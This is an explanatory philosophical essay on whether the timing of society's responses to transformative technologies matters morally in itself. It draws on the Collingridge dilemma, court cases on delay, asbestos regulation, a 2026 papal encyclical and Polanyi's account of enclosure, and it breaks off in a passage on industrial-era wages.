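# Does the speed of society's response to a transformative technology matter morally in itself?

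## What does it mean to say that the speed of a response matters in itself?

When a powerful new technology spreads, legislatures pass statutes, regulators write rules, courts decide who pays for injuries, firms adopt the technology or avoid it, and churches and international bodies condemn or endorse it. Some of these responses come within months and others after decades. Arguments over whether a response came too late or too soon are mostly about results, such as how many people fell ill in the meantime or how many useful products a hasty rule kept off the market. Some ethicists and political theorists think the timing of a response matters morally even when it doesn't change the results. Others think timing matters only because of its results.

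The speed of a response matters in itself if it has independent moral significance, which is moral weight beyond its effects on outcomes. An outcome here is the state people end up in (who is ill, dead, rich or free), leaving aside how they got there. A factor has instrumental importance if it matters only because of what it brings about. The speed of a fire engine is instrumentally important, since nobody would care how fast it drove if fires did not spread. The question is whether the speed of a parliament or a regulator also matters only for its effects.

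### Transformative technologies and institutional responses

A transformative technology is one whose spread changes the economy, politics or daily life of whole societies. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) identifies "practically irreversible change" as the common feature of such technologies, meaning change that no group could undo, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Electricity is the paper's clearest example. Many people would probably die if a society tried to give it up now, because hospitals and trade depend on it. Nuclear weapons have few economic uses, yet they permanently changed the calculations of great powers. The agricultural and industrial revolutions were more transformative still, since they changed the character of civilisation as a whole.

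Irreversibility explains why timing gets so much attention in this field. If people could easily withdraw a technology at any time, a slow response would have fewer lasting effects. When a technology becomes so built into social life that altering or withdrawing it is very hard, this is usually called entrenchment.

An institutional response is whatever legislatures, regulators, courts, churches, firms and international bodies do about a technology, including condemning, regulating, slowing or adopting it. A school that buys a new device in its first year on sale has responded quickly, so a fast response need not be restrictive. *The technology triad* (Hopster and Maas, 2023) describes several routes within the law alone. Lawyers can apply old rules by analogy, as when they treat autonomous weapons like any other weapon. They can stretch old rules, as US copyright law does by covering copies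 made "by any method now known or later developed". Or legislators can write new rules, such as the European Union's AI Act. A judge can draw an analogy in the first case that comes to court, while a statute may take years, so there is seldom a single date on which a society responded.

### The pacing problem

Technology tends to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it, which lawyers call the pacing problem. This is partly because of how institutions work. Legislatures have time for only a few subjects in a session and often wait for a disaster before taking one up. Agencies must prepare long analyses before they can issue a rule that will survive in court. Judges follow precedent, and a single case can run for years. When a US federal appeals court ruled on the antitrust case against Microsoft in 2001, the conduct at issue was six years old and the software was already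 obsolete.

A law can also stay in force after the knowledge behind it is outdated. In 1958, when carcinogens seemed rare, the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Evidence soon mounted that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts blocked them, and Congress did not loosen the rule until 1996.

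Some causes of delay would remain even if institutions ran better. Hopster and Maas point out that nobody can predict well how people will take up a technology, so regulators may disagree in good faith about whether to permit or restrict it. New technologies also fit old categories badly. For example, different regulators have classed cryptocurrencies as a currency, a security and a commodity. Technology can also unsettle the values people would use to judge it, as some think information technology has done to truth and trust. Hopster and Maas also note that the pacing problem has critics, and that a newer approach to technology law drops the assumption that law can never keep up.

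Delay can have good causes. *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, from the American Academy of Actuaries, counts waiting for information among the good causes of regulatory lag. If a regulator rushes to write rules for a new innovation, the effort is wasted if the innovation fails, and the rules may regulate too much or too little. Timeliness is the fit between when an institution acts and when the situation calls for action, so an institution can fail at it by acting too early as well as too late. A gap between technology and law is therefore not necessarily a failure of timeliness.

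### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a legislature that could pass any law in an afternoon would face a difficulty that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that, on this argument, people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have them and can change it. Collingridge thought that people often lack either the knowledge or the ability. He wrote that controlling a technology is hard because at first, while people can still steer it, they know too little about the social harm it will do to justify interfering, "but by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". He called this the dilemma of control, and later writers named it after him.

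Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Now everyone can see these effects, but change is hard. He thought this was because developed technologies depend on one another, so changing one means changing many others. A law-review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, also describes political entrenchment, in which people and institutions adjust their behaviour to the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it form around it and obstruct control.

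Collingridge thought it hopeless to predict a technology's effects, so he advised decision-makers to prefer choices whose mistakes can be found quickly and corrected at little cost. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling stress his related advice to keep several technical options open so that society does not come to depend on any one of them. Croy objects that Collingridge's advice still requires the prediction he gave up on, because making mistakes easier to correct costs money and somebody has to decide how much to spend. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution any better than they could have foreseen the pollution itself.

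Croy himself thinks most technologies lie somewhere between ignorance and rigidity. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. If he is right, there is often a period when people know something about a technology's consequences and can still change a good deal. The moral question applies most clearly in that period, because it is hard to blame an institution for acting too late or too soon if it never had a better time to act.

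Collingridge stated his dilemma in terms of harm and cost, which explains why good timing is difficult but doesn't support the idea that timing matters apart from results. Genus and Stirling, however, present his wider work as an attempt to give people whom decision-makers usually leave out some influence over the direction of technology. On that reading, people may lose influence as well as a good result when a technology becomes entrenched. Whether losing that influence is bad in itself is a separate question.

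### Two speeds

How fast a technology develops and spreads is distinct from how fast institutions respond to it. Someone who complains of a gap between the two speeds may mean that the response is too slow or that the technology is too fast.

In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, the law professor Gary Marchant focuses on society's response to AI. He recommends soft law, meaning codes, standards and guidelines that governments do not directly enforce, though he concedes that it is far from perfect. The chemist Thomas Vogt, in *How fast should we innovate?* (2016), asks how fast a given technology should develop and whether public bodies should speed it up or slow it down. For products that depend on scarce metals, he wants regulation to lengthen product lives and so slow the run of small upgrades, while researchers hurry to find more abundant substitutes. The same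 journal also published a reply titled *We need to innovate fast* (2016). Governments can influence the speed of technology by funding research, letting firms deduct development costs from tax, and requiring long trials before a new drug goes on sale.

Slower spread of a technology can ease the Collingridge dilemma as well as the pacing problem, because some harms take time to show. Lung cancer in asbestos workers took about twenty years to appear, and slower adoption would have exposed fewer people in the meantime. But waiting does not reveal effects that appear only once a technology is widespread, such as smog, which a few cars do not produce.

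The distinction matters because different arguments about timing support different changes. The argument that officials wrong people by delaying action on a known danger supports a faster response, but it gives no reason to slow a technology that officials can keep up with. An argument that people need time to think before a technology becomes part of their lives supports slowing the technology. It may also count against a faster response, since a parliament that legislates in a week has caught up with the technology partly by cutting discussion short. Suppose a technology and its regulation both became ten times as fast. Regulation would lag no further behind than before, but citizens would have a tenth of the time to make up their minds. People arguing about the current pace of AI can easily overlook this possibility.

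### Four claims about timing

People who say that timing matters morally may have any of these claims in mind:

- (a) Earliness, or slowness, is good in itself.
- (b) Lateness or haste wrongs someone even if the outcome is the same.
- (c) Timing is a part of something that matters in itself, such as a fair procedure.
- (d) Timing matters only through outcomes.

Claims (a), (b) and (c) are versions of the view that timing has independent moral significance. Claim (d) is the rival view. Both sides can agree that timing matters through its outcomes, often enormously, but they disagree about whether it matters only through them.

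It is hard to believe that an early or slow response is good in itself, regardless of what it responds to. Even Steen (2021), who advocates slowness in *Slow Innovation*, says plainly that the point is not to slow things down for the sake of it. He uses the word "slow", borrowed from the Slow Food movement, to draw attention to values other than speed and efficiency. In one project, he had engineers spend a day with police officers or with people caring for a relative with dementia. Managers thought this was a waste of time, but Steen wants innovators to be proud of such slowness.

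The idea that bad timing can wrong someone is different, because it requires a person with a complaint. Suppose a woman could visit a sick friend on Monday but waits until the following Monday, and the delay doesn't affect his recovery. He may still feel that she let him down. He can feel this without thinking that prompt visits are good in themselves, since he would see little value in her rushing to his bedside when he was well.

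Time can also be constitutively important, meaning that it is part of something else that matters. A court that gives a defendant one hour to prepare has not given him a fair trial, even if he is guilty and the sentence is right. Having enough time to prepare is part of what a fair trial is, not a separate cause of its fairness. Time can matter in this way even when no individual has a complaint. For example, a parliament may hold a rushed and therefore poor debate without wronging any particular citizen.

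Vogt's reasons for slowing some innovations all concern results, such as depleted metals and designs that are worse because engineers settled on them too soon. His argument is therefore instrumental, though he does not use the term. Steen's position is less clear. He writes that responsible innovation would be practically impossible without time for participation and deliberation, but his essay leaves open whether that time is a means to better products or part of treating citizens properly.

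### Two governments and one product

Historical cases are a poor guide to which of these claims is right, because slow responses to real dangers usually also have worse results. Someone who condemns the slowness may be reacting only to those results. Philosophers try to separate slowness from its results by using contrast cases, which are pairs of imagined cases that differ in only one respect. If the moral verdict changes between them, that one difference must explain the change.

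Suppose two countries, Norland and Sudland, ban the same insulating material on the same day, after it has made a thousand people gravely ill in each. Norland's government learned of the danger that week, but Sudland's officials had read a report on it ten years earlier and done nothing. An earlier ban in Sudland would have saved nobody: all of the victims breathed in the dust before the report was written, there was no treatment that a warning could have helped them get, and by luck everyone who bought the material afterwards stayed well. The officials did not know this when they failed to act, and they had no good reason to wait.

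The two bans come on the same date, and the victims fall ill at the same times. So even someone who accepts temporal neutrality, the view that when a benefit or harm occurs makes no difference in itself to how much it matters, can ask whether the two governments differ. They were equally slow if we measure from the invention of the material or from the first injury. Their speeds differ only if we measure from the day each government knew, in which case Norland took a few days and Sudland took ten years. A claim about the speed of a response therefore needs to specify when the measurement starts.

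Many readers will feel that Sudland has done something worse, though philosophers disagree about how far to trust reactions to cases this artificial. It is harder to explain why it is worse. The thousand victims were already beyond help when the ten years began. The later buyers were not harmed, though they ran a risk that their government knew about and they did not. Perhaps Sudland failed all its citizens, whom it had undertaken to protect, or perhaps its way of making decisions was defective whether or not anyone had a grievance. Or perhaps it wronged nobody, and its officials only showed that they are careless and will cause deaths next time, in which case the worry is about outcomes after all. If Sudland wronged someone by waiting, whom did it wrong, and what did it owe them?

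## Does a late response wrong people even when the outcome is the same?

Sudland's officials took ten years to ban a material they knew was dangerous, and by luck the delay made nobody ill. There are three ways to argue that they still wronged their citizens. The government may have owed people protection as soon as it knew of the danger, in which case it met that obligation ten years late. By making people wait, the officials may have treated them as if they mattered less. Or ignoring a warning may be wrong in itself, whatever happens afterwards.

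### Paying a debt late

In April 1963, Martin Luther King Jr. was jailed in Birmingham, Alabama, for leading demonstrations against racial segregation. Eight white clergymen had called the demonstrations "unwise and untimely" and advised Black residents to rely on negotiation and the courts. King replied in *Letter from Birmingham Jail* that he had heard the word "Wait" for years, and that it had almost always meant "Never". He wrote that Black Americans had waited more than 340 years for rights that already belonged to them under God and the Constitution, and he cited a jurist's saying that "justice too long delayed is justice denied".

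The argument depends on people already having these rights. A government can choose when to introduce a new benefit, such as an extra public holiday, but if it withholds something people have a right to, it wrongs them for as long as it does so. Promising to provide it next year doesn't make withholding it this year any less wrong. King especially criticized the white moderate who thinks he can "set the timetable for another man's freedom".

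King did not think that speed is good in itself. He wrote that time is neutral and that people can use it well or badly. His own movement had twice postponed its demonstrations that spring to avoid confusing the issues in the city's mayoral election. But the people who chose those delays were living under segregation themselves, and King objected to delay that others chose for them.

Segregation did harm every day it lasted, so the Birmingham case cannot show that lateness is wrong when it does no harm. In "Letter from Birmingham Jail," King describes having to tell his six-year-old daughter that she could not go to an amusement park because it was closed to Black children. Someone who cares only about outcomes can agree with the letter. To test whether lateness is wrong in itself, we need a case such as a debt whose late payment leaves the creditor no worse off.

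Suppose a man borrows £500 from a neighbour and promises to repay it on 1 March. He repays it a year late, with enough interest to make up for the wait. The neighbour never needed the money and had forgotten the date. Most people would still say that the borrower broke his word and should apologise. If they are right, a late payment can wrong someone without making him worse off. They would also expect only a short apology, which suggests that the wrong is slight when the delay does no harm.

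For this argument to apply to a technology, an institution must have a duty to act by a certain time. A government has such a duty if it has undertaken to protect people and has learned of a danger, or if it has promised compensation to people injured by a product. But a parliament that does not yet understand a technology's effects owes nobody a statute about it, so the argument gives it no reason to hurry. The argument also does not apply to how soon a government should subsidise a promising invention.

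One objection is that the wrong here is the withholding, and that lateness only measures how long it lasted. This seems correct, but it doesn't support the view that timing matters only through outcomes, because the withholding wrongs the neighbour even though he ends up no poorer. It does show that slowness matters morally because it violates somebody's right. If nobody has a right to a response by a certain time, this argument doesn't show that a slow one is wrong.

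### Being kept waiting

Long waits can also offend people because of what they imply about who matters. *Patients of the State* (2012), by the sociologist Javier Auyero, describes poor people in and around Buenos Aires waiting for identity cards and welfare payments. Others, in a shantytown called Flammable beside a petrochemical compound, were waiting for the authorities to move them off contaminated land. Officials told people to come back another day, often without giving a reason. Auyero argues that people who are repeatedly made to wait like this learn to act as patients of the state instead of citizens. They learn to sit quietly to get what they need, because complaining gets them sent to the back of the queue.

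The political theorist Elizabeth Cohen describes a more formal kind of waiting in *The Political Value of Time* (2018). States often grant a right only after a set amount of time. A foreigner, for example, must live in a country for a certain number of years before applying for citizenship, and the years stand in for qualities harder to measure, such as loyalty or knowledge of the country. Such rules look fair because a year is the same length for everyone, but Cohen argues that they become unjust when a state treats some people's time as worth less than others', as when it makes one group wait much longer for the same right. Robert Goodin's *Temporal Justice* (2010) likewise treats control over one's time as something a society can distribute fairly or unfairly, like money.

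None of these works is about how fast governments should regulate inventions, so applying their arguments to technology is a reconstruction. If officials removed dangerous insulation from a rich district's schools within a year but took ten years to remove the same insulation from a poor district's, parents in the poor district would have a complaint, even after learning that by luck no child in either district had fallen ill. They would have no such complaint if every district had waited ten years because the country had only a few trained crews.

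That suggests the complaint is about rank, meaning who has to wait for whom. If so, a response that is equally slow for everyone wrongs nobody in this way. The people of Flammable might not accept this. Officials could keep them waiting without having to explain why or say for how long, and that would be humiliating even if nobody else were served faster.

Still, the length of a wait seems to matter mainly as evidence of disrespect. A week's delay caused by contempt is more insulting than a year's delay caused by a flood. Officials can remove much of the insult without acting any faster, by giving reasons, naming a date and putting everyone in the same queue. So the argument supports equal treatment and honest explanation at least as strongly as it supports speed.

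A recent vote in France comes close to a real case of a late response with no material effect. In May 2026 the National Assembly voted 254 to 0 to repeal the Code Noir, a royal decree of 1685 that classed enslaved Africans in the French colonies as property. France had abolished slavery in 1848 and the decree had no legal force, so the repeal changed nobody's legal position. In *After Pope Leo's Slavery Apology, the Harder Reckoning Begins*, published in JURIST, recent law graduate Cecilia Akoko Attiogbe Atayi calls the repeal symbolic, but she also thinks it came late and mattered. If she is right, a legislature can be late in doing something that has no material effect.

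A defender of the outcome view can reply that the decree had effects all along, because it reminded the descendants of enslaved people that the state had once recorded their ancestors as property. This reply is plausible, but it counts an insult as an outcome, and so departs from the ordinary idea that outcomes are about who ends up ill, dead, rich or free.

### Ignoring a warning

The third argument concerns the institution that failed to act. A man who drives home drunk and hits nobody has still done wrong, because he had no right to risk other people's lives. Similarly, officials whose job is to watch for a danger do wrong if they receive a warning and ignore it. They cannot defend themselves by pointing to the good outcome, because they had no way of knowing things would turn out well when they ignored the warning.

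On this view, the longer an office ignores a warning, the greater its fault, because each day is another missed chance to correct the mistake. An official who ignores a report for a day may only be busy, but if the report is still unread after ten years, the office has had thousands of working days in which to act. A delay involves no such fault if there was no warning or if there was a good reason for it.

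Someone who thinks timing matters only through outcomes can accept much of this. They can judge decisions by the results that could be expected at the time rather than by how things happened to turn out, and ignoring a warning about a deadly material has terrible expected results. This explains why the officials acted badly, but less clearly why a citizen who stayed well has her own grievance against them, rather than just sharing the general view that they are unfit for office.

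Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a formal teaching letter), *Magnifica Humanitas*, is unusually direct in admitting that the Church acted late. The letter, which the Vatican presented on 25 May 2026, is mostly about artificial intelligence, but paragraph 176 deals with slavery (reprinted in full in Hattrup, 2026, *The apology and thank you in ‘Magnifica Humanitas’ (full quotes)*). Leo writes that we cannot judge the past as if today's moral criteria had always been available, but that nobody can "deny or diminish the delay" with which society and the Church came to denounce slavery. He says the Church had always affirmed the dignity of every human being but took eighteen centuries to recognise explicitly that slavery was incompatible with it. He calls this a wound in Christian memory and asks for pardon in the name of the Church.

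A white correspondent in Texas used the same stretch of time as an excuse when he told King that he might be in too great a hurry, since Christianity had needed almost two thousand years to achieve what it had. King thought this wrongly assumed that the mere passing of years cures injustice. Leo says that the Church's understanding developed gradually, but he still asks pardon for the eighteen centuries.

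Whether the Church was culpable for being slow to condemn slavery depends partly on whether anyone had warned it. In the fourth century Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, preached that nobody could own a being made in the image of God. In the sixteenth century Bartolomé de las Casas, a Spanish friar, condemned the cruelty of slavery in the Americas. Long before the nineteenth century, then, some Christians had concluded from the Church's own premises that slavery was wrong, which makes it harder to say that the idea was unavailable.

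Still, the apology is weak evidence that delay is wrong in itself, because Leo apologises for much more than delay. He says the Holy See intervened several times, at the request of sovereigns, to regulate and legitimise subjugation, including in some cases the enslavement of "infidels". Attiogbe Atayi names two of the decrees, *Dum Diversas* (1452) and *Romanus Pontifex* (1455). McLellan (2026), in *In AI encyclical, Pope Leo moves church's needle on slavery, just war*, notes that Gregory XVI did not call the slave trade "inhuman" until 1839, and that Leo XIII's encyclical on abolition followed in 1888. But even if the Church had condemned slavery in 1460, it would still have had to apologise for the 1455 decree.

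The delay very probably had bad results too, though it is hard to say how bad. In 1537 Paul III forbade the enslavement of Indigenous Americans, but colonists kept enslaving them. Even if an earlier, universal condemnation would also have freed nobody, many people would still think the Church should have spoken. It preached the dignity of enslaved people, so it owed them a plain statement that others were violating that dignity. People care about the Code Noir for the same reason.

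No single pope lived through more than a small part of the eighteen centuries, so it is hard to say who was late. John Paul II asked forgiveness for the slave trade in 1985 and 1992, but he spoke of the sins of Christians. Anna Rowlands, a professor of Catholic social thought at Durham University who took part in the presentation, told reporters that Leo was making slavery a question for the whole Church, and McLellan thinks Leo ties the failure more directly to the institution and to former popes. The argument from ignored warnings needs a similar claim about institutions. Staff leave a ministry every few years, so a fault that grows over decades must belong to the ministry itself, not only to the people working there at any one time.

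Leo draws a duty of vigilance from this history. In paragraph 177 he applies it to human trafficking and other new forms of slavery, including those that technology makes easier, for example through online recruitment of victims. Elsewhere in the encyclical he worries about people who label data or moderate content for AI companies, and those who mine rare minerals for devices. Rowlands reads him as saying that a later pope should not have to apologise for failing to notice forms of subjugation connected with AI.

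So the two paragraphs do not demand that governments regulate AI faster, although readers could easily think they do. Leo did speak about technology in general at the presentation, where the Black Catholic Messenger quotes him calling for vigilance with Saint Paul's words, "Let us not sleep as others do", and saying that decisions about technology must never be separate from conscience. But he did not present those remarks as a lesson from the Church's delay over slavery.

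Another passage comes closer to treating lateness as a fault apart from its results. In paragraph 138, Leo thanks the journalists who exposed abuse in the Church, then says the Church must not wait for others to force it to face uncomfortable truths about itself. If the journalists were going to publish anyway, the public would have learned the truth whether or not the Church spoke first. He evidently thinks the Church should have spoken first. Results could also explain his view, since an institution that waits for others to expose it will hide whatever they fail to find.

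### What judges presume about delay

Courts have to decide what to do about people who suffered a long delay and cannot prove that it hurt them. In February 1980 a US grand jury indicted Marc Doggett for conspiring to import and distribute cocaine. He had left for Colombia by the time police came to his parents' house, and the courts accepted that he did not know about the charges. He returned through customs in New York in 1982. He then married, earned a degree and found a job managing computer operations, all under his own name, while drug agents assumed he was still abroad. In September 1988 the Marshals Service ran a credit check on people with outstanding warrants and found him within minutes.

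In *Doggett v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that the delay had violated Doggett's right to a speedy trial. Doggett could not name any witness or evidence he had lost. Justice David Souter wrote for the majority that a defendant can rarely prove this kind of damage, because when memories fade and papers disappear, so does the proof that they would have helped. The majority therefore presumed that so long a delay had harmed his defence, and held that this presumption grows stronger as time passes. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that Doggett had suffered none of the harms that the right exists to prevent. He had not been in jail awaiting trial, and he could not have been anxious about charges he had never heard of.

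This presumption supports the instrumental reading. A judge who thought the delay was wrong in itself would not need to presume that it did damage. Souter presumed damage because he thought it likely and nearly impossible to measure.

Another part of Souter's opinion is harder to explain this way. He wrote that if the government had looked for Doggett with reasonable diligence, the claim would have failed however long the search took, unless Doggett could show specific harm to his defence. If the government had delayed on purpose to gain an advantage at trial, he would almost certainly have won. Suppose agents hunt for one defendant for eight and a half years and forget about another for just as long. Only the forgotten defendant goes free, even though witnesses' memories fade equally in both cases, so the agents' inattention can explain the different results but harm to the defence cannot.

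A supporter of the outcome view can reasonably answer that freeing the forgotten man gives officials a reason to keep track of their cases, while freeing the other man would teach them nothing because they were already trying. Both explanations fit the decision, so it doesn't settle which is right.

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people the right to a hearing within a reasonable time. Italy's courts violated this right so often that in 2001 the country passed the Pinto Act to compensate people for slow proceedings. Four members of the Scordino family received 2,450 euros between them for three and a half years of excess delay. After legal costs, they had 153.50 euros each. In *Scordino v. Italy* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the award was manifestly unreasonable, since it was about a tenth of what the Court usually gave in similar Italian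 cases.

The family also argued, more boldly, that slow courts had "stolen" time from them, and that everyone in their position was therefore due the same minimum sum, with more on top according to what was at stake. That is close to saying that delay is an injury in itself, whatever its effect on the litigant. The judges did not go that far. They held that excessive delay is strongly presumed to cause distress or similar harm, but that a state can rebut this presumption, and that in some cases there is little or no harm. Italy's highest court had already said that a state could do so, for example, by showing that the wait caused no anxiety, or that it suited a litigant who had known from the start that he would lose.

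So compensation depends on harm, but the finding that the state broke its duty does not. To decide whether proceedings took too long, the judges look at how complex the case was, how the parties and the authorities behaved, and what was at stake for the person concerned. They consider whether the delay caused distress later, when they decide compensation. The judges also refused to measure what was at stake only by the final result. A litigant whom the delay did not harm can therefore win a ruling that the state violated his rights but receive no money. This is the best legal support for the idea that lateness can wrong someone without harming him.

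The reasonable-time rule does not conclusively show that delay is wrong in itself, because lawmakers can have practical reasons for a rule that people can break harmlessly. A driver who speeds down an empty road commits an offence, but that does not show that high speed is wrong in itself. The guide *The length of civil and criminal proceedings in the case-law* quotes the Strasbourg judges' own explanation of the rule, which concerns results. They said that delays might endanger the "effectiveness and credibility" of justice. In *Scordino*, the judges also said that prevention is the best solution, and that a remedy which speeds up a case is better than one which only compensates for the delay afterwards.

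Both cases are disputes between one person and the state, which a response to a technology seldom is. *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), also from Strasbourg, is a closer parallel. An association of older Swiss women argued that their government's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. Swiss courts had dismissed the case, partly because they thought there was still time to keep warming below the critical limit. The Strasbourg judges were not convinced, and ruled that a state must act "in good time" to cut emissions. They found that Switzerland had not done so, since it had missed its own target for 2020 and had set no national limit on its remaining emissions.

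The association won, but four women who had sued as individuals did not, because the judges did not think that climate change had affected them severely enough. The court condemned a late response without finding that it had injured any particular person. The judges also did not require proof that the harm would have been avoided without the state's failure. It was enough that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. A government that ignored a warning and was lucky would probably fail this test. But the test still bases the duty to act in good time on what action could be expected to achieve, so it supports the view that timing matters because of its expected results.

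### A century of asbestos

Manufacturers put asbestos, a fibrous mineral that resists fire, into insulation, brake linings, roofing and ships. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that its dust was injuring workers and that the particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a European Environment Agency collection of case studies on hazards that governments were slow to control, begins its asbestos chapter with her report. In 1906 a French inspector described about fifty deaths among workers at an asbestos textile mill. The British factory department considered the matter in 1911 and 1917 and both times decided there was too little evidence to do more.

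In 1930 a British government study found that two-thirds of long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Rules to control dust followed in 1931, but they covered factories that made asbestos products and left out most of the workers who used those products, such as the men who fitted insulation in shipyards. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that the Rochdale workers had a high risk of lung cancer. By 1960 doctors in South Africa had linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that usually appears decades after exposure. The European Union agreed to ban the remaining uses in 1999, 101 years after Deane's report.

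Only part of the century was delay. One inspector's observations in 1898 justified an investigation, but probably not a ban on a material that also protected people from fire. The case for strict dust control everywhere was strong by 1930, and the case for a ban was strong by the early 1960s. If the British officials who declined to act in 1917 failed, it was by not investigating further. Their successors in 1965 had much less excuse, because others had investigated by then.

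The European Environment Agency cites a Dutch study of the harm from this last stretch of delay. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. The study estimated that a ban in 1965, when the link to mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared the country about 34,000 victims and 19 billion euros in building and compensation costs. The Dutch authorities expected 52,600 victims in total between 1969 and 2030. Such estimates depend on assumptions about what builders would have used instead and whether they would have obeyed the ban. Even if the true figure were half as large, the delay would have been a disaster whether or not timing matters in itself.

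The delay made the 34,000 ill, so we don't need to treat lateness as a separate wrong to explain how it wronged them. But the same figures imply that about 18,600 people would have become victims even if the ban had come in 1965. Most of them had presumably breathed in the fibres by then. They may have a grievance about what governments failed to do in 1930 or 1950, but the delay after 1965 did not cause their illness. An unknown number of other people worked with asbestos between 1965 and 1993 and stayed well.

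In March 2004 the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, held the state liable for the illness and death of workers like these, who had been exposed to asbestos. It said that the authorities responsible for preventing risks at work must stay informed of the dangers, commission studies where necessary, and take the most suitable measures that current knowledge allows. France had no specific rules on asbestos exposure before 1977. After that it had exposure limits, but until 1995 the authorities commissioned no proper study of whether workers were still in danger.

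This ruling makes heeding warnings a legal duty and extends that duty to looking for risks that nobody has warned about. The families won because the fault had contributed to an illness, not because the judges treated inattention as a compensable injury in itself. A worker who spent thirty years in the same dust and stayed healthy could not have claimed on this basis.

He might have had another claim. In 2010 the Cour de cassation, which hears civil appeals, allowed some workers exposed to asbestos to claim compensation from their employers for living in fear of disease, even though they were not ill. This helps people whom the ordinary rules leave out, but it still compensates an effect, the fear, which begins when a worker learns about the danger. A worker who never learns of it has no claim, even though his employer treated him just as badly.

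Apart from illness and fear, the delay can most convincingly be blamed for taking away a choice. A shipyard worker in 1970 who had known what the doctors knew could have demanded a mask, asked for higher pay or looked for another job. His government could have told him and did not. He lost that choice whether he died of mesothelioma from asbestos dust he had inhaled in 1950 or lived to be ninety. This loss fits the argument about debts, since he was entitled to the warning while he could still use it, and the argument about standing, since the people exposed to the dust seldom decided how long it was acceptable to wait.

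This wrong seems to count for less than the harm that delay causes. If the Dutch government had banned asbestos in 1965 for a bad reason, such as pleasing the makers of a rival product, and had never read the medical reports, its officials would have been just as inattentive and would have told workers just as little. But about 34,000 fewer people would have become victims, and it is hard to believe that anyone would prefer what actually happened.

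## Does the rate of a change matter apart from where it leads?

The delay over asbestos was bad largely because people kept breathing in the dust during it. Other technological changes leave most people better off in the end, and no government could have prevented them for long. The economic historian Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that the speed of such changes still matters. He wrote that the rate of change is "often of no less importance than the direction of the change itself", and that people can often control the rate when they have no say in the direction. Scholars of international political economy seldom take up this idea, according to CIPS's *The Rate of Change and the Role of the State* (2025).

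### Slowing the enclosures

Polanyi's example is the enclosure of English farmland under the Tudor and early Stuart monarchs. Villagers had long held rights to graze animals and cut wood on land they did not own, and they lost those rights when the landowner enclosed it. Many landowners then turned ploughed fields into sheep pasture, because wool paid well and sheep needed few workers.

Polanyi accepted that enclosure was an improvement. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as open land, and the wool eventually gave work to spinners and weavers in the same countryside. But landlords tore down houses before enough of this work existed. An official document of 1607 described the conflict as between the poor man's "Habitation" and the gentleman's "Improvement".

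For about 150 years, until the 1640s, the Crown tried to hold back enclosure. A statute of 1489 aimed to limit the emptying of villages, an Act of 1515 forbade landowners to convert ploughland to pasture, and in 1517 Cardinal Wolsey set up commissions to find out who was doing it. Landowners went on enclosing. Nineteenth-century historians concluded that the laws had been useless, and one of them, James Gairdner, took the frequent repetition of the Acts as proof.

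Polanyi thought that these historians had applied the wrong test. A law that fails to stop a change may still slow it down, and he suggested that this was the purpose. Evicted families needed time to find other work, and the new trades needed time to grow. If evictions came faster than new jobs, people starved or took to begging, and jobs that appeared thirty years later were no use to them. He therefore objected to economists who excused the evictions by pointing to the long run. He argued that in a country without a working labour market, nobody could assume that new jobs would make up for the lost ones, and the immediate damage had to count as final until somebody showed otherwise.

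He also thought that changing too fast could alter where a society ends up. In Spain, he wrote, sheep farming expanded until it ruined the soil, which never recovered. People who care only about where a society ends up can accept this claim. His claim about evicted families is more relevant here, because it would hold even if England had ended up equally rich whether the change was fast or slow.

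The Crown may not have slowed enclosure much. Teng (2018) judged the proclamations and Acts of 1489 to 1549 ineffective, since enclosure riots had broken out in parts of England by the 1530s and Kett's Rebellion followed in 1549. Polanyi himself reports that enclosers packed juries with their own servants, and that a lord could sometimes escape a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across his pasture. *Halting and Reversing Enclosure in the 1630s*, published by the land-rights campaign The Land Is Ours, describes the royal courts as a means of extortion that levied huge fines and then let the offenders carry on. Such fines work like a tax, so they may have discouraged some landowners, but they would slow enclosure much less than a ban.

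The market may also have done some of the slowing. By the seventeenth century, as Polanyi acknowledges, landowners were enclosing for crops much more often than before, and crops needed more workers than sheep did. Also, according to *Enclosing the English Commons*, an Oxford case study, most enclosed land in Britain was enclosed through Parliament, which had sided with the enclosers against the Crown.

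Polanyi overstates his case when he writes that England escaped grave damage only because the Crown held enclosure back. His chapter doesn't estimate how fast enclosure would have gone without the laws. But his reply to Gairdner is logically sound. The fact that enclosure continued doesn't show whether the laws slowed it, because that depends on what would have happened without them.

### Wages in the early Industrial Revolution

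Polanyi thought that a similar catastrophe struck England about 150 years later, when nobody remembered how the Crown had handled the first one. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) gives figures for part of it. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46%, but the average real wage (what a wage would buy) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen names the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, around the time the period ended.

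The worst years for wages in the Industrial Revolution were from 1800 to 1830. Output per worker grew by about a fifth, but the average real wage did not grow at all. A man who started work at fifteen in 1800 was forty-five by 1830, and he had probably died by the time his grandchildren benefited greatly from industrialization.

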